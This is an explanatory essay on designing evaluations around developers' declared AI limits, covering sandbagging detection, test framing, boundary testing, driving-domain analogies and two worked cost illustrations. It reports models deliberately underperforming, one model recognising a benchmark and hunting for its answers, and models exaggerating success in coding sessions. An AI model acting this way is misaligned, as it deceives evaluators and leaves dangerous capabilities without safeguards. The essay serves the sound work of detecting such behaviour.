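OpenAI has since reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model held back in biology tests, but he says this suspicion comes more from a general concern about underperformance than from the scores. The model's small drop in scores on the tests for the High level could equally come from chance or a change in refusals.

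Recognising a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. It found them in two cases and failed in 16. An evaluator who learns that a model recognised a test therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower the result to correct for it.

### What evaluators compare

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is hard to detect because evaluators may not know how well the system can perform. They therefore look for differences between results that should be similar.

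Evaluators can run the same tasks under different framings, such as once as an official test and once as ordinary work. A large gap in scores suggests that the framing affects effort, although the new wording may simply have made the task clearer. A small gap is weaker evidence, because the model may have either tried equally hard both times or recognised both versions as tests. Chance can also hide a real difference. With 200 separate questions under each framing and scores near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an evaluator would often miss a drop of less than ten points.

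Psychologists use a related check on people who may be faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a guesser. With four options and 100 questions, a guesser would get 17 or fewer right less than 5% of the time, so a score that low suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that when researchers tried this on small language models, the models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

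Training the model on the task is a stronger check, because it can raise the score however the test is framed. In experiments on models trained to hide a skill, training on one correct answer was often enough to raise the score. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. For tasks beyond human ability, the evaluator may have no correct answers to train the model on.

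Real use can reveal an ability that no test brought out, much as road measurements exposed Volkswagen's test-detecting software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its assessment of AI companies' internal models partly on such evidence, including the companies' accounts of how they used the models and public information about real-world performance. METR also set eight open-ended challenges and considered what it would have expected to see but had not.

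But few users seriously attempt the most dangerous tasks, and safeguards may stop those who do, so a lack of reported successes is weak evidence of a capability limit. Real use can also make models look more capable than they are, because models cheat there as well as in tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions. The study found that models often exaggerated their success, and Transluce flagged nearly 2% of the sessions for severe misbehaviour.

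### Is underperformance a small problem or a fatal one?

There is a good case that deliberate underperformance matters less today than poor elicitation. When AISI raised the token budget, its time-horizon estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, with no sign that the models had been holding back. An evaluator with limited money would probably find more undetected ability by paying for longer runs than by looking for deliberate underperformance. METR is also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR thinks this suggests OpenAI would notice more serious problems too.

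The opposing view is that underperformance leaves every declared ceiling without support, because failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried. Finding no spontaneous cases doesn't answer this objection if the search would have missed most of them. For example, if an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is holding back, and uses a check that would catch this one time in five, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%. METR is reassured for now, but says it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.

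The first view is more convincing about the likely size of today's errors, and the second about what a ceiling has to assume. More tokens can narrow an ordinary elicitation gap, but they don't help if the model is deliberately underperforming. Even so, "every ceiling" is too strong, because a model would have to underperform consistently across different framings, after training on correct answers, and in real use. A ceiling can still have good support where evaluators can make all these comparisons, but it has much less in areas such as designing new pathogens, where correct answers are scarce and real use offers almost no evidence.

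## Using a declared limit to design an evaluation

The procedure below turns a developer's statement, the evaluator's own question and a limited budget into tests and a decision. It works whether the declared limit is too high or too low, but the evaluator has to choose early which error to look for, because the tests that expose an overstated context window differ from those that expose a limit set too low.

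### A procedure in six steps

1. Classify the limit as an operating rating, a declared score or a declared ceiling. An announcement may contain all three, and each needs its own test.
2. Recover the conditions behind it: the model version, harness, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. If the developer won't supply one of these, note the gap.
3. Decide which error would do harm. A buyer mostly worries that the system does less than the developer stated, and a safety evaluator that it does more.
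4. Choose test points inside the limit, at it and beyond it.
5. Write down which results will lead to acceptance, which to rejection and which to neither.
6. Record what the tests left out and what would make the result obsolete.

Step 5 has to come before the results, because an evaluator who has already seen a score of 92% can easily decide that 92% is good enough.

Many published evaluations neglect step 6. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described each aspect of the evaluation. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.56 for their assumptions and 0.35 for their access and resources. These scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the tests were bad. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to state when a result stops applying, for example after further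 training or a change in how people use the system.

### Testing inside, at and beyond the limit

Software testers often concentrate on the edges of what a program should accept, a method called boundary value analysis. If a form accepts ages 18 to 65, they try 17, 18, 65 and 66, plus one age from the middle to represent the rest.

AI evaluators can likewise test a model well inside, at and beyond a declared limit. Tests well inside the limit show whether the setup works. If the model fails there, the harness may be at fault, and failures further out are weak evidence about the model's capability. Tests at the limit check the developer's statement, and tests beyond it can show that the declared limit is too low. If the limit is an operating rating, these tests also show what happens when a user exceeds it. A model's success rate usually changes gradually, unlike the response of a form that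 either accepts or rejects an age, so evaluators need many runs at each point.

Tests beyond the limit matter most for a ceiling. Let c be the hardest level at which the model can pass and t the hardest level in the test suite. The highest level the evaluator can observe is

min(c, t)

Suppose a developer declares that its model can't do tasks longer than four hours, and the evaluator's suite stops at four hours. A model that can do 40-hour tasks will get the same perfect score as one that can do only four-hour tasks. If the model failed the four-hour tasks, that could show that the declared limit is too high, but no result could show that it is too low. An evaluator who sees a perfect score on the four-hour tasks should add longer ones before reporting anything about the limit.

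### How automated driving uses a declared domain

Makers of automated driving systems declare an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is built for. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines the term, gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

J3016 also sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives within its domain, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and at Level 5 it has no restricted domain. The standard describes these levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns the level it designed the system for, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify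 a level. A system designed for Level 5 isn't automatically reclassified as Level 4 if it encounters a road it can't handle. A buyer can therefore learn from "Level 4" who is supposed to deal with a failure, but not how well the car drives.

Regulators of driverless vehicles want more evidence than a declared level of automation. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, then monitor their vehicles in service (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than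 on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs.

Nobody can drive every combination of conditions, so testers divide the domain into classes and sample scenarios from them. The mix they choose affects the result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be

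(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% ≈ 90.7%

Either tester could have reached this figure by reweighting their results. Wiesbrock therefore assigns a probability to each condition in a domain and draws test cases in those proportions.

This gives a good estimate of average performance but little information about rare conditions. If fog makes up 0.5% of driving, a representative sample of 200 scenarios will contain about one with fog. Evaluators need extra tests at the edges of the domain and should reweight those results before adding them to the average.

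The effect of a false declaration on test coverage depends on whether it includes too many conditions or too few. Suppose a manufacturer declares that its driving system can handle three kinds of weather, four kinds of road and five speed bands, which makes 60 combinations. If it wrongly includes heavy rain, the tests will cover heavy rain and probably reveal the failures. If it instead leaves heavy rain out, but drivers can still switch the system on in it, the tests can cover all 60 declared combinations and miss 20 others. The manufacturer will then report 100% coverage, although the tests covered only 75% of the combinations in which drivers can use the system. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that operating outside the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain, even if the system is physically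 capable of the task.

Tests outside the domain should therefore check whether the system recognises that it has left the domain and responds safely. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes the same behaviour for AI agents. For example, an agent built for market research should refuse to take part in margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money to cover possible losses.

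### Agents in military command

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting the driving method to agents that help commanders. Testers would declare one bounded role for an agent, such as planning or giving advice, and sample scenarios from it. They would then report how much of that role they had covered, since nobody can list everything an agent might do.

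Richard and colleagues see two limits to this approach. The conditions of a military operation are harder to list in advance than driving conditions such as weather, road type and speed. Military agents also face an enemy who can look for the conditions the testers left out, so how often conditions arose in the past is a poor guide to what the enemy will do.

Dividing actions into classes can also hide a dangerous case. In one of their examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both proposals fall in the same class because they reassign a unit, so a tester who samples one case per class might check only the harmless one.

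An agent that keeps notes from one shift to the next can also behave differently even if its software stays the same. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes certificates tied to a specific version of an agent, which may not be enough in this case. Evaluators should record what was in the agent's memory during the test and give the result an expiry date. Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from 240 documented testing practices and other literature, and ran no experiments.

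### Illustration 1: a million-token window for a legal archive

The firm, prices and pass marks in this example are invented. A law firm wants to load 800,000 tokens of contracts into a model with a stated context window of one million tokens, then ask it to compare clauses in two or three named contracts. The limit is an operating rating, and the harmful error would be to overestimate how well the model uses the window. The developer doesn't state an accuracy for this task, so the firm sets its own pass mark of 90% correct answers.

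The firm's lawyers write 200 questions with answers. Forty are about clauses that the contracts don't contain, because models sometimes invent clauses. For each question, the firm places the relevant contracts at random positions among a new random selection of other contracts, which serve as filler. It asks the same questions at three input lengths, changing only the amount of filler, and gives the model up to 50,000 tokens to reason and reply.

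| Input length (tokens) | Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Well inside the limit, to check that the model can do the task | 200 |
| 800,000 | The planned load | 200 |
| 950,000 | At the limit, with room for the reply | 200 |
| 1,050,000 | Beyond the limit, to see whether the service rejects the text | 20 |

A model whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would get 188 or more answers right about 3% of the time, and 172 or fewer about 4% of the time. The firm therefore passes a length at 188 or more, which is 94% and four percentage points above the standard, and fails it at 172 or fewer. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would pass at any one length about 80% of the time, so the firm accepts some risk of rejecting a good model.

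| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All three lengths pass | Use inputs of up to 950,000 tokens |
| 200,000 and 800,000 pass, 950,000 doesn't | Limit inputs to 800,000 tokens |
| 200,000 passes, 800,000 gets 173 to 187 | Ask 200 new questions at 800,000, or use shorter inputs |
| 200,000 passes, 800,000 fails | Split the archive into parts of 200,000 tokens |
| 200,000 gets 173 to 187 | Ask 200 new questions at 200,000 before relying on any length |
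| 200,000 fails | Don't use the model for this task |
| The service accepts 1,050,000 tokens | Check whether it drops any text, and count tokens before sending |

If the service rejects the longest input, it is working as the developer stated. Asking new questions after an unclear result gives a model that answers 90% of questions correctly a second attempt, which raises its overall chance of passing from about 3% to 6%. Splitting the archive prevents the model from comparing contracts that are in different parts.

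The runs use about 411 million input tokens, which cost about $2,050 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The questions would cost $10,000 if each took a lawyer 15 minutes at $200 an hour.

The firm should record that it hasn't tested scanned documents, other languages, later versions of the model or questions that require counting across the whole archive.

### Illustration 2: a ceiling based on 20 failures

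Suppose a developer declares that its model can't break into a small company network, based on 20 failed attempts. Each attempt was limited to 2 million tokens, and the developer used only four networks. The harmful error here would be to set the limit below what the model can actually do. Even if the attempts were independent, the results would be compatible with a success rate of up to almost 14%.

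The evaluator first decides how small a success rate to rule out. In this invented case, the developer's monitoring blocks any attacker after five attempts. A success rate of 1% per attempt would then give each attacker a 4.9% chance of breaking in, which the evaluator decides to tolerate. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failed attempts in a row. If attackers could open new accounts, they would get more attempts, so the evaluator would need to rule out a lower rate with a larger sample.

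The evaluator gives the model better tools than the developer did, switches off its safeguards and raises the token budget to 50 million. The model first attacks 20 very easy networks, which it should be able to break into. It then makes one attempt on each of 299 newly generated networks at the declared level. Every attack has ten steps, and the software records the model's progress through them during the run.

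The evaluator also needs a margin for untried prompts and tools, so they decide that every run must stop at least three steps before the end. They have to choose this number by judgement because no formula can give it.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model fails on most of the easy networks | Repair the setup and start again |
| It breaks into at least one of the 299 | Reject the ceiling, apply the safeguards and test harder networks |
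| No break-in, but a run completes eight or nine steps | Report "cannot rule out", apply the safeguards and improve the tools |
| No run gets past step seven, but runs still progress after 25 million tokens | Leave the ceiling undecided and raise the budget |
| No run gets past step seven or progresses after 25 million tokens | Accept the ceiling for this version, these tools and five attempts |

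The last decision also assumes that the model tried, so the evaluator still has to check for deliberate underperformance.

A single break-in is enough to reject the declared limit if someone has read the log and ruled out a shortcut or a scoring error. The evaluator shouldn't require the model to repeat it, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all of the next 20 attempts.

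AISI paid roughly $10 a run for this budget, so 299 runs would cost about $3,000. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could block an attacker after five attempts. Testing to the same standard for an attacker who makes 100 attempts would take about 5,840 runs and cost about $58,000. The 299-run test would also have about a 74% chance of recording no successes from a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

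### When to rely on the developer's figure

Testing isn't always worth the money. The legal test costs about $12,000, including the lawyers' time. Suppose the firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the model isn't good enough, and that the test would almost certainly reveal this. The test is then worth running if relying on a bad model would cost more than about $120,000. A missed clause in a large deal could cost that much, but a mistake in sorting old newsletters would not.

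A buyer can reasonably rely on a declared score if mistakes would do little harm and be easy to notice. Independent replication makes the score more trustworthy, provided the buyer's tasks, tools and model version resemble those in the replication. For example, CAISI successfully re-ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on science questions, but this was little help to anyone who wanted the model to rewrite programs.

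Relying on the developer is much harder to justify when a false ceiling would leave a dangerous ability without safeguards, or when the developer doesn't disclose how it tested. The cost calculation also works badly for ceilings because nobody knows the probability of a severe attack and most of the harm would fall on others. A developer that counted only its own losses would test too little.

Evaluators with little money can start with a smaller test. The law firm could ask 29 questions at 800,000 tokens, which would cost about $116 for input and $1,450 for the lawyers. If the model gets all 29 right, the firm can accept it for that length, because a model with 90% accuracy would do so less than 5% of the time. If it gets seven or more wrong, the firm can reject it. If it gets one to six wrong, the firm needs to run the full test. A model with 99% accuracy would pass the small test about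 three times in four, but one with 95% accuracy would pass less than a quarter of the time. Using both tests also raises the chance that a model with 90% accuracy passes at the planned length to nearly 8%.

A small test can refute a declared limit but can't confirm it. Twenty runs at 50 million tokens each would cost about $200. If the larger budget had raised the model's success rate to 10%, there would be an 88% chance of at least one break-in across the twenty runs. Outside evaluators often can't switch off the developer's safeguards, though, so some failures may reflect refusals rather than inability.

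Others may cite a small test as confirmation of the declared limit. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting that they "did not refute" the limit and giving the number of runs in the same sentence. A small test reported this way is better than none, because it can catch the worst errors before anyone pays for a larger test.
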